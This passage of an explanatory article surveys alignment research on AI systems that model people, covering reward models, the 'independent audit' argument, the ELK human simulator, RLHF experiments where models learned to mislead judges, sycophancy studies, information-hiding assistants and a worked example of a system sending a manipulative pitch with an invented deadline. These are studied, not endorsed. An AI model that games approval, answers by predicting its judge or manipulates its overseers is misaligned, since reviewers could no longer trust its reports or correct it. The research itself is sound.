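# Human models in AI: why systems that model people closely raise safety concerns

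## What a human model is and why alignment research relies on them

In AI safety research, a human model is a representation inside an AI system of people's preferences, judgements, thinking or behaviour. Engineers build some human models on purpose. For example, a company that wants a helpful chatbot may first train a separate program to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Other human models form unintentionally, because a system that learns from human writing or video also learns a good deal about the people who produced it. Most methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, rely on the system learning about people. There is also a smaller line of work on whether that learning is itself a source of danger.

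Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave the term this use in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Their definition covers any model that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, approval or observed behaviour, as well as attempts to imitate human thinking or behaviour for other reasons. It therefore includes both a small network that scores video clips and a working replica of somebody's mind. Whether a given worry applies often depends on which of the two is meant.

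### Why alignment methods put people in the loop

Nobody knows how to write down most of what people want in a form that a machine can optimise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, where a programmer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Researchers usually get around this difficulty by having the machine learn the goal from people.

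When a system learns from human feedback, people compare pairs of its attempts, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The system then trains to score well with the reward model. Christiano and colleagues hired raters to compare clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the same problem as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Only the human knows the goal, but both receive the same reward based on it, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2016 and 2017, trains a system to copy human experts who have AI assistants. The improved system then becomes the experts' next assistant, and the cycle repeats. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving,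 Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner.

Kumar and Garrabrant observe that human modelling is part of the basic setup in all of these, though they allow that some of the technical results might carry over if an algorithm replaced the person. Christiano and colleagues had already run their method this way for comparison, replacing the human rater with a program that always picked the clip with the higher score in the underlying task. This substitution only works where somebody has already specified the score, and their method was meant to work without one.

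### What people want and what they approve

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish actual preferences from procedures for evaluating them. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, which they may not fully know themselves. An evaluation procedure is any stand-in for these preferences, such as a rating, an approval, or what looks good to someone with little time and partial information. Kumar and Garrabrant class human models with these procedures and give the example of a highly accurate predictor of whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. Even if its predictions were always correct, it could be a poor guide to which outcomes are good, because people would sometimes regret saying yes.

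Goodhart's law gives reason to expect this gap to grow. The law says that when something optimises a measure hard, the measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate this with teaching to the test. A student who studies the material gets a test score that reflects her knowledge fairly well. But if she studies only past tests, her score reflects skill at passing tests, and the higher it climbs, the less it reveals about her knowledge of the material. Human approval is likewise a reasonable guide until a powerful system starts working to raise it.

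### Four kinds of human model

The reward model in learning from human feedback is a model of what people will approve of. It scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If two clips total $a$ and $b$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $e^{a}/(e^{a}+e^{b})$. This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it resembles the Elo rating system in chess. If the first clip leads by two points, the prediction is 88%. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that raters answer at random a tenth of the time, even when the choice is obvious. The adjustment lowers the 88% to 84% and keeps any prediction from exceeding 95%.

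The adjustment is a small model of a different kind, one of how people think and err. Such assumptions are easy to get wrong. *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, reports that most work in the area still assumes people judge a clip only by the rewards earned within it, although Knox and colleagues challenged this in 2022 as a poor description of how people choose. If the robot is about to topple in the last frame, a viewer may well mark the clip down because she expects it to fall, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

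Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning aims to model what people want. The robot assigns probabilities to possible goals and updates them as it watches a person act. But it sees only actions, and to infer goals from them, it needs an assumption about how the person chooses actions. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person who needs office supplies makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at some weight between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 minus that weight.

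Suppose her weight for paperclips is 0.51. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02 to her, because one of each is worth only 1.00. A robot that assumes she is working alone learns only that she prefers paperclips. If it started with every weight equally likely, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. Now suppose she makes one of each to signal that she has almost no preference, and the robot understands the signal. She loses 0.02 at the first step and gains 4.1 at the second. The same preference leads her to act differently depending on whether she is working alone or teaching, so a robot with a wrong model of how she thinks will also misjudge what she wants. The original formulation also assumed that the human is rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan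 and colleagues, 2018) showed how to relax that assumption.

All of these models could describe people in general, but a model can also describe one particular person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave an early warning about such models in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). He pointed out that running a highly detailed model of him to predict how he would answer "Who are you?" would produce the answer "I am Eliezer Yudkowsky."

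He was describing a simulation, which he contrasted with more abstract prediction using an example from astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with cycles and epicycles that did not much resemble the solar system. Later ones used the laws of gravity to simulate a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, accurately enough to deduce that Neptune existed from the real planet's deviations from the predicted path. A statistical predictor of people is closer to the epicycles. The reward model, as far as its design goes, turns clips into numbers without stepping through anyone's deliberation, while a detailed simulation would reproduce those steps. Many models could fall in between, abstract about most of a person and detailed about the part that matters for the prediction.

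### Models that nobody asked for

The human models described so far are explicit, meaning that someone set out to build them or at least to estimate what they estimate. Implicit human models arise from the task or the data. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a city. No one has told it to study people, but people will ride the trains, and the task is hard even to state without some information about them. They think that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about people, since a puzzle carries traces of its designer and the problem the designer had in mind.

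The training data can matter as much as the task. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Today's general-purpose language models are in the second group, so even without an explicit reward model, they would retain whatever they had absorbed about people from the text.

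### A matter of degree

Kumar and Garrabrant tended to treat human modelling as a yes-or-no choice. They wrote that if it is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad one, it is best not to do it at all. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, thought this division leads to too many mistakes. In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, he proposed rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that a system's rating depends mainly on what its makers want it to do, and less on the source of its training feedback. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself rates near the bottom. An AI for sales and marketing rates near the top however it is trained, because its job is to persuade customers. On Shah's view, a physics system could learn from human feedback without learning very much about humans.

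Garrabrant replied that methods like amplification and debate require people to judge how the system reached its answer, as well as the answer itself. This process-level feedback brings in a lot of information about people even when the task does not. Shah accepted this for physics, where he guessed that process-level feedback might multiply the human information in the system by ten (a number he said he had made up). For marketing, he put the increase at about 1%. Shah's claim about the task therefore still holds, except for subjects that have little to do with people, where avoiding human models looks most feasible.

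Kumar and Garrabrant use mutual information to measure how much a system has learned about people. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H(X)$ is the initial uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning $Y$. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

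If an examiner prefers one of two page layouts, and each is equally likely to be the preferred one, there is one bit of uncertainty about the preference. If a system picks its report's layout at random, the report gives no information about the examiner, so the mutual information between the layout and the preference is zero. If the system has learned the preference from the examiner's past marks and always uses that layout, the preference can be read from the report, and the mutual information is one bit. If the system picks the preferred layout three times in four, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

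Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real AI system. Garrabrant conceded in 2021 that the calculation is intractable in practice, that it requires someone to specify a probability distribution first, and that he did not mean it as the test of whether a system models people. One listener suggested excluding information about physics and other background facts, which people and machines would share anyway. Garrabrant suspected that the right concept, a logical analogue of mutual information, did not exist yet. Placing a system on Shah's scale still requires judgement.

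### How the concern developed

Yudkowsky's December 2008 post dealt with a single danger, that an AI which predicts people closely enough might create people inside itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called moral harm of this kind mindcrime in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Between about 2015 and 2017, judging by the dates in LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital described a behaviorist genie, an AI that carries out limited tasks and may model minds only in an approved, simple way. The entry already linked mindcrime with a second problem, that an AI that understands its programmers well could manipulate them.

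In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant published an essay that broadened the argument for caution about human models. By February 2021, when he spoke with Shah, Garrabrant thought the strongest reason for caution was the difficulty of overseeing a system that is allowed to think about people at all, a reason the essay had left out.

The essay raises four concerns. The first is that human approval becomes weaker evidence of quality when the system has a model of what humans approve. The second is that bugs do more damage in a system that holds information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish values that engineers encode wrongly, manipulation of the people in charge, and threats from outsiders who exploit a system that cares about human values. The third is mindcrime. The fourth is that a system built to predict people, who pursue goals, may come to contain parts that pursue their own goals,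 though Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human modelling raised this risk only slightly. They did not present these concerns as decisive, and they asked for more practical work on AI without human models alongside the existing research.

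## The independent audit argument: when human approval stops being good evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant give most weight to their concern about checking an AI's work. Their example in *Thoughts on Human Models* is again the AI that designs a city's mass transit system. Its developers think they have solved the safety problems but are not certain. They first run the system in isolation on data for an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities to test it in unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable every time and come with supporting metrics and arguments. The developers then have to decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

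Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more readily if the system had no human model. The developers cannot measure directly how good a design is, so they have to judge it by how it looks to them. They might approve a design because it would move people around the city well, or because its maps are clear and its weak points are on pages that reviewers tend to skim. A system that models its reviewers can get better at winning their approval without getting better at designing transit.

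Kumar and Garrabrant expect such a system to fool its reviewers to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. A system with an accurate human model might avoid this by taking into account that people don't want to be fooled. But the developers would then be relying on the system to have learned that preference correctly, which is one of the things they wanted to check.

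The developers have lost an independent audit, a check by a judge whose reactions the system could not fit its output to. In the comparison with a student who studies only past exam papers, the human model corresponds to the past papers, people's actual preferences to the material, and the audit to the exam. Kumar and Garrabrant also describe this in terms of the mutual information between the system's output and the reviewers' judgement, which is higher when the system has a human model. But that measure does not separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. A system that has learned that elderly passengers avoid stairs has also learned something about people, and its stations will be better as a result.

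### The argument in numbers

Suppose 10% of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they approve 90 of the 100 good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones, so an approved design is good half the time. Now suppose a model of the reviewers lets the system make 60% of its bad designs look good enough to be approved. The reviewers then approve 90 good designs and 540 bad ones, so an approved design is good only about 14% of the time.

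This calculation assumes that knowledge of people does nothing for the designs themselves, which is where the argument can fail. If the same knowledge raises the share of good designs to $g$, the chance that an approved design is good becomes

$$\frac{0.9g}{0.9g + 0.6(1-g)}.$$

This is more than one half whenever $g$ is above 40%. For example, if half the designs are good, an approved design is good 60% of the time, and the developers are better off than with the system that had no human model.

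Even then, the review provides less evidence than it did before. It originally raised the chance that a design was good from 10% to 50%. With 40% good designs and better-disguised bad ones, it raises the chance only from 40% to 50%. The developers are mostly relying on the system's tendency to produce good designs, which they cannot observe independently. If $g$ is still 10%, they approve 63% of the designs they see, and if it has risen to 40%, they approve 72%. Both rates look like a huge improvement on the original 18%, but an approved design is good one time in seven in the first case and one time in two in the second.

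### Selection by developers and selection in training

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that avoiding human models would not remove the problem entirely. When developers see a strange design, they reject it, debug the system and try again. Over many rounds they tend to keep the versions that pass their review, including any that pass only because they happen to look good. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation.

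Suppose developers are choosing among versions of a system that all produce good designs 10% of the time. In half of the versions, bad designs fool the developers 10% of the time, and in the other half, 60% of the time. The developers pick a version at random, look at one design, and keep the version if they approve the design. If they always approve good designs, a version they keep will be one of the more misleading ones about 77% of the time, even though no version contains any information about the developers.

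Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than in-loop optimisation, where the system itself works towards approval, because in-loop optimisation acts much more often. Developers might look at a few dozen versions, while a training process can score a vast number of outputs against a model of what people approve of.

The two pressures can also act together, as they did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. Users complained that the new version was obsequious, and the company withdrew it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI attributed the behaviour to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Before launch, some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users in a trial rated it favourably. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, those trials also use thumbs-up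 and thumbs-down feedback, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The trial was therefore a poor independent audit, and the testers' unease was closer to one, because the trial tested the model partly on the same kind of reaction that the training had rewarded.

### Predicting the judge instead of answering honestly

Reviewers who suspect a problem, such as a tunnel that would flood, could ask the system about it, but its answer might not be honest. Paul Christiano has pointed out that a system trained on questions and approved answers might learn either to answer honestly or to predict what the human judge would say. He called the second strategy the instrumental policy, and in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) he connected it with Kumar and Garrabrant's essay.

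*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI operates the machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond is safe. Some series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. A second part, the reporter, is meant to reveal this information by answering questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

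The trainers can label only the cases they understand, so they train the reporter on simple robberies where the answer is plain. Two different kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from only the video and the plan of action. The two disagree only when a plan would fool a person, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

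Because both reporters give the same answers in training, the training score doesn't favor the honest one. If the trainers mislabel one example in a hundred, the score favors the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99%.

The human simulator may also be easier to learn than the direct translator. A direct translator has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. This could be simple if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space and the question is where the diamond is, but very hard if the predictor represents the world in a way that has no neat human counterpart. A human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, and a system that already has one for other purposes can reuse it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the report, considers cases in which the human simulator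 is much simpler and faster. One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The follow-up found that a reporter could earn the reward by using that state as a random seed to pick among answers a person might believe.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work even in the worst case. They did not show that training would produce a human simulator, and wrote that it is not obvious which reporter training would find. Christiano also doubted that hiding information about people would solve the problem well. Still, the argument gives a concrete reason why a human model inside the system might matter, which is that the system can use this ready-made part to produce dishonest answers.

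### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the gap between approval and quality. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small language model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so they could check the judges as well as the models.

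For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one. For the programs, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average.

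They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
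|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The quantity in the last column, which rose from 10% to 60% in the transit calculation, rose here by 18 to 24 percentage points. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' own tests even when it was wrong. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but had errors that were easier to find. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on correctness,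 accuracy improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this set-up. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the training code cut them off after about 480. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this left 86–88% of examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the passage, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to pick the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

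They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back, accuracy stayed close to chance. They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges, so they have not shown that people would judge the corrected model accurately. In the programming experiment, they found that the code had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

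Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check long documents either. They stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent. In the corrected experiment, the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, so being right was a good way to earn approval. In the original, the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so there was little to improve except persuasiveness. Training against a model of human approval therefore does not always produce misleading answers, but it is most likely to when good answers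 are hard to produce and hard to check, as with a transit plan whose faults would take twenty years to show.

Human judges can also use AI critics. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes work in which people who used an AI critic found more bugs in code than people working alone. A good critic lowers the share of bad work that people approve, but some AI behaviour may be too difficult for people to evaluate, according to the same paper. The critics it describes had learned from human feedback, so they do not provide a fully independent audit.

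### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them when they should not, is the most studied way of winning approval without deserving it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the condition under which training on approval makes sycophancy worse. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Agreement with a user's false belief increases if and only if the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user.

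Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and each answer that agrees scores one point higher than a correction. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%, and with $\beta = 2$ it raises it to 65%. If the model already corrected the belief so reliably that it agreed only 0.1% of the time, even the stronger training would raise the rate to only 0.7%.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Selecting for approval, by generating more replies and keeping the one with the highest score, made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

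It is less clear that human raters are to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. Across three datasets, the more agreeable reply led by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When replies addressed mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but raters in Community Alignment, a dataset covering five countries, favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Ratings are also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings from one end of the scale to the other, and suggested that people often have no real preference about routine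 replies.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the instructions given to AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters, can also encourage agreement. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had a language model write marking instructions for each. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong about the facts. A small model trained with these instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values.

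Sycophancy also makes questioning a system a less reliable way to audit it. If a reviewer challenges an answer and the system backs down, the reviewer will take this as a sign that the answer was wrong. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may learn in training to treat any challenge as a sign of error, and so defer to people who are mistaken. A reviewer who is wrong about tunnels could then talk the system out of a sound design.

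None of these results shows that the trained systems had a model of their judges. A reward model is a human model, but it is part of the training process and separate from the system people end up using. That system could become sycophantic just because agreeable replies scored well, much as breeding can make a flower redder without giving it any information about the breeder. The system has to pick up the user's opinion from the question, but it needs no theory of the user. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, even the training used no learned human model, only two easy tests, and people still missed errors in the resulting programs. Removing information about people from a system would not be enough to prevent such failures if its developers kept training it for approval.

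### Whether stored profiles increase sycophancy

Some experiments come closer to testing the effect of knowledge about a person, because they compare an already trained model's replies with and without information about its user. Chatbots increasingly have such information, since many store facts about their users between conversations.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how several models responded when given the students' conversations or profiles distilled from them. The test used ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint of this. Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. Adding a profile raised this by 45 percentage points.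 The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

Knowledge of the user doesn't explain all of this. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for part of the effect. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user. In a second test, which gives better evidence, Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain government policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. The conversation history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer the student's politics correctly, its explanations moved towards them by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

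Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users, 14 models and 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the accuracy of the information also mattered. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points.

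Storing information about users also creates new ways for a chatbot to agree with them wrongly. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, includes questions about things the user never told the chatbot, to see whether it will confirm them anyway.

These experiments support the audit argument more directly than the experiments on training do, because they vary only the information the model has about the user. That information makes the model more likely to tell the user what she wants to hear, and she is often the only person checking the reply. But the effect is small in some models and absent in others, which suggests that a system can have information about its user without using it this way.

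### Assistants that hide information for good reasons

The audit argument supposes that the system's aims might differ from the reviewers' actual preferences. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) showed that an assistant can have reason to hide things from a person even when it shares all her goals. The paper extended the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game to cases where neither player can see everything.

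In one example, a person asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of a piece of software, only some of which will work with the rest of her system. The assistant can tell which ones will work but cannot message her. Its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whichever one she picks will work. This leaves her better off, even though she sees less than she would have without the assistant.

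If she understands what the assistant is doing, the shortened list gives her more information than the full one, because every version still on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always a best joint strategy that hides nothing in this broader sense, and that the assistant doesn't need to remove anything if it can tell her what it has observed. They warn that the second result assumes messages take no time or effort and that people understand them, which is often untrue in practice.

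An assistant may also hide things to learn what a person prefers. Suppose it needs to find out which of two kinds of computer she prefers, but only one kind is available. It could disguise one of the machines as the other kind and see which she picks. It would have no reason to do this if she could state her preference.

The incentive most relevant to human models comes from people's mistakes. In another example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 to her, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the value she expects from it, so she makes more mistakes when the options are close.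 With the manual, she gets 3.86 on average. With the summary, she always expects the better setting to be worth 4, so she makes fewer mistakes overall and gets 3.93 on average. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the details, and it can work this out only because it has a model of how she errs.

This makes missing evidence hard for a reviewer to interpret. If the transit system leaves the less promising routes out of its report, the reviewers have less to check, whether the system is hiding the weaknesses of its plan or sparing them a decision they would probably get wrong.

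The same framework can also give an assistant reason to reveal its failures. Suppose an assistant tries to install software that a person needs for an experiment, and it succeeds half the time. Running the experiment is worth 1 to her if the installation worked and -2 if it failed. By default, the computer keeps no record of whether it worked, so her best choice is to skip the experiment and get 0. If the assistant turns the record on, she can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which is worth 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with Lang and colleagues (2024), who showed that training on human feedback can reward a system for hiding its error messages.

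## The argument that modelling people is close to manipulating them

An assistant might predict that its user will make fewer mistakes with a summary than with the full manual, and so give her the summary. It would be using knowledge of her weaknesses to help her. The same knowledge would be just as useful to an assistant built to steer her towards a worse setting. Kumar and Garrabrant think this overlap is dangerous, and argue that a system that models people accurately is only a small step away from one that manipulates them.

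### Manipulation, persuasion and help

Manipulation means influencing people by exploiting their errors or weaknesses in ways they would object to if they understood what was happening. Many everyday tactics fit this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives examples, including making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours (gaslighting) and letting them know that you will sulk if they refuse (emotional blackmail).

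*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that a Google model could manipulate people when told to. The paper treats manipulation as one form of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the other person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias. Coercion restricts their options by force, and deception is manipulation that deliberately plants a false belief. On this account, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it is an attempt to undermine their ability to decide for themselves. If it succeeds, it may also leave them worse off.

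Real cases are harder to classify. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about recent crashes. The crashes really happened, but it is still manipulation if he is counting on you to overrate a danger you have just heard described. Graphic warnings about smoking work in much the same way, frightening people without telling them anything new, yet Carroll and colleagues don't think these clearly count as manipulation. The difference is that the traveller would probably resent the technique on learning how it worked, while a smoker who wants to quit might be grateful for it.

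Some philosophers define manipulation by the manipulator's intentions, which works badly for AI. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes the common view that AI systems have no intentions, and warns that they might manipulate people without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if its behaviour makes sense as planning for that effect, but they found no agreed way to measure this. Other researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Software that orders a student's maths exercises to help her learn would then count as manipulative, because it has to change what she believes to be of any use.

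If manipulation depends on what people would object to, a system needs some representation of their actual preferences to recognise manipulation. A system with no human model could still avoid manipulating people, but only because it would lack the information about them that manipulation requires.

### One prediction, two objectives

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant say that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation" in design space, the set of all systems that engineers might build, arranged so that similar designs are near each other. They expect that the first AGI may differ slightly from the intended design, because its builders will make coding errors or be confused about what they are doing. The designs near the intended one therefore need to be safe too.

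A system that had started working against its operators could use a good psychological model of people to infer which mistakes they will make, which security loopholes they will overlook, and how they will respond to different behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant have in mind hacking and concealment as well as manipulation in the ordinary sense.

The step from modelling people to manipulating them can be small. Suppose an official has to approve or reject a transit plan, and the system that designed it can send her one of three messages. A function inside the system predicts how she would respond to each.

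| Message | Chance that she understands the plan's main weakness | Chance that she approves the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain account of costs and benefits | 80% | 45% |
| Full technical report | 50% | 40% |
| Short pitch with an invented deadline | 30% | 75% |

The system sends the plain account if its objective is to maximise the official's understanding, and the pitch if its objective is to maximise her compliance. Both versions run the same function on the same messages and differ only in which column they use to choose. The function also improves both versions' results by about the same amount. If the system picked a message at random, the official would have a 53% chance of understanding the weakness and the same chance of approving the plan. Using the function raises understanding by 27 percentage points in the first version and approval by 22 points in the second.

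Developers may want both approval and understanding. If approval has weight $w$ and understanding has weight $1-w$, the plain account scores $0.80 - 0.35w$ and the pitch scores $0.30 + 0.45w$, so the pitch scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.625. The official therefore receives the same honest explanation at any weight from 0 to 0.6, but at 0.65 receives the pitch with its false deadline instead.

### Two senses of closeness

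The word "close" could mean that a system that models people is likely to turn into one that manipulates them, because of a bug, a badly chosen weight or further training. It could also mean that someone inspecting the two systems would find it hard to tell them apart.

The risk of drift depends on much more than how many lines of code would have to change. Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation AI systems learn in practice to come from training that happens to reward it. They add that a system has little incentive to influence people if its outputs barely affect them. It has more opportunity if it plans over a long period, since a recommendation algorithm can't get anyone addicted in a single step. The transit system would tend to drift towards the pitch if its training rewarded approvals, but it would have much less incentive to do so if training rewarded officials' scores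 on a quiz about the plan.

The systems can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a second official is most likely to approve after reading the plain account. Both versions would send him that account, so their outputs would be identical. An inspector who looked inside would find the same function and the same predictions, because the function fills in both columns every time.

Formal analysis of incentives does not settle the question either. Carroll and colleagues describe causal influence diagrams, which map how a system's actions affect its score. A system has an incentive to influence someone if a path from its actions to its score runs through that person's state of mind. The transit system has such a path under both objectives, since understanding the plan and being persuaded by it are both states of the official's mind. The maths software has one too. The diagram shows which systems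 have an incentive to influence people, but it takes further judgement to decide which of them would do so in a way that people would mind.

### Garrabrant's restatement

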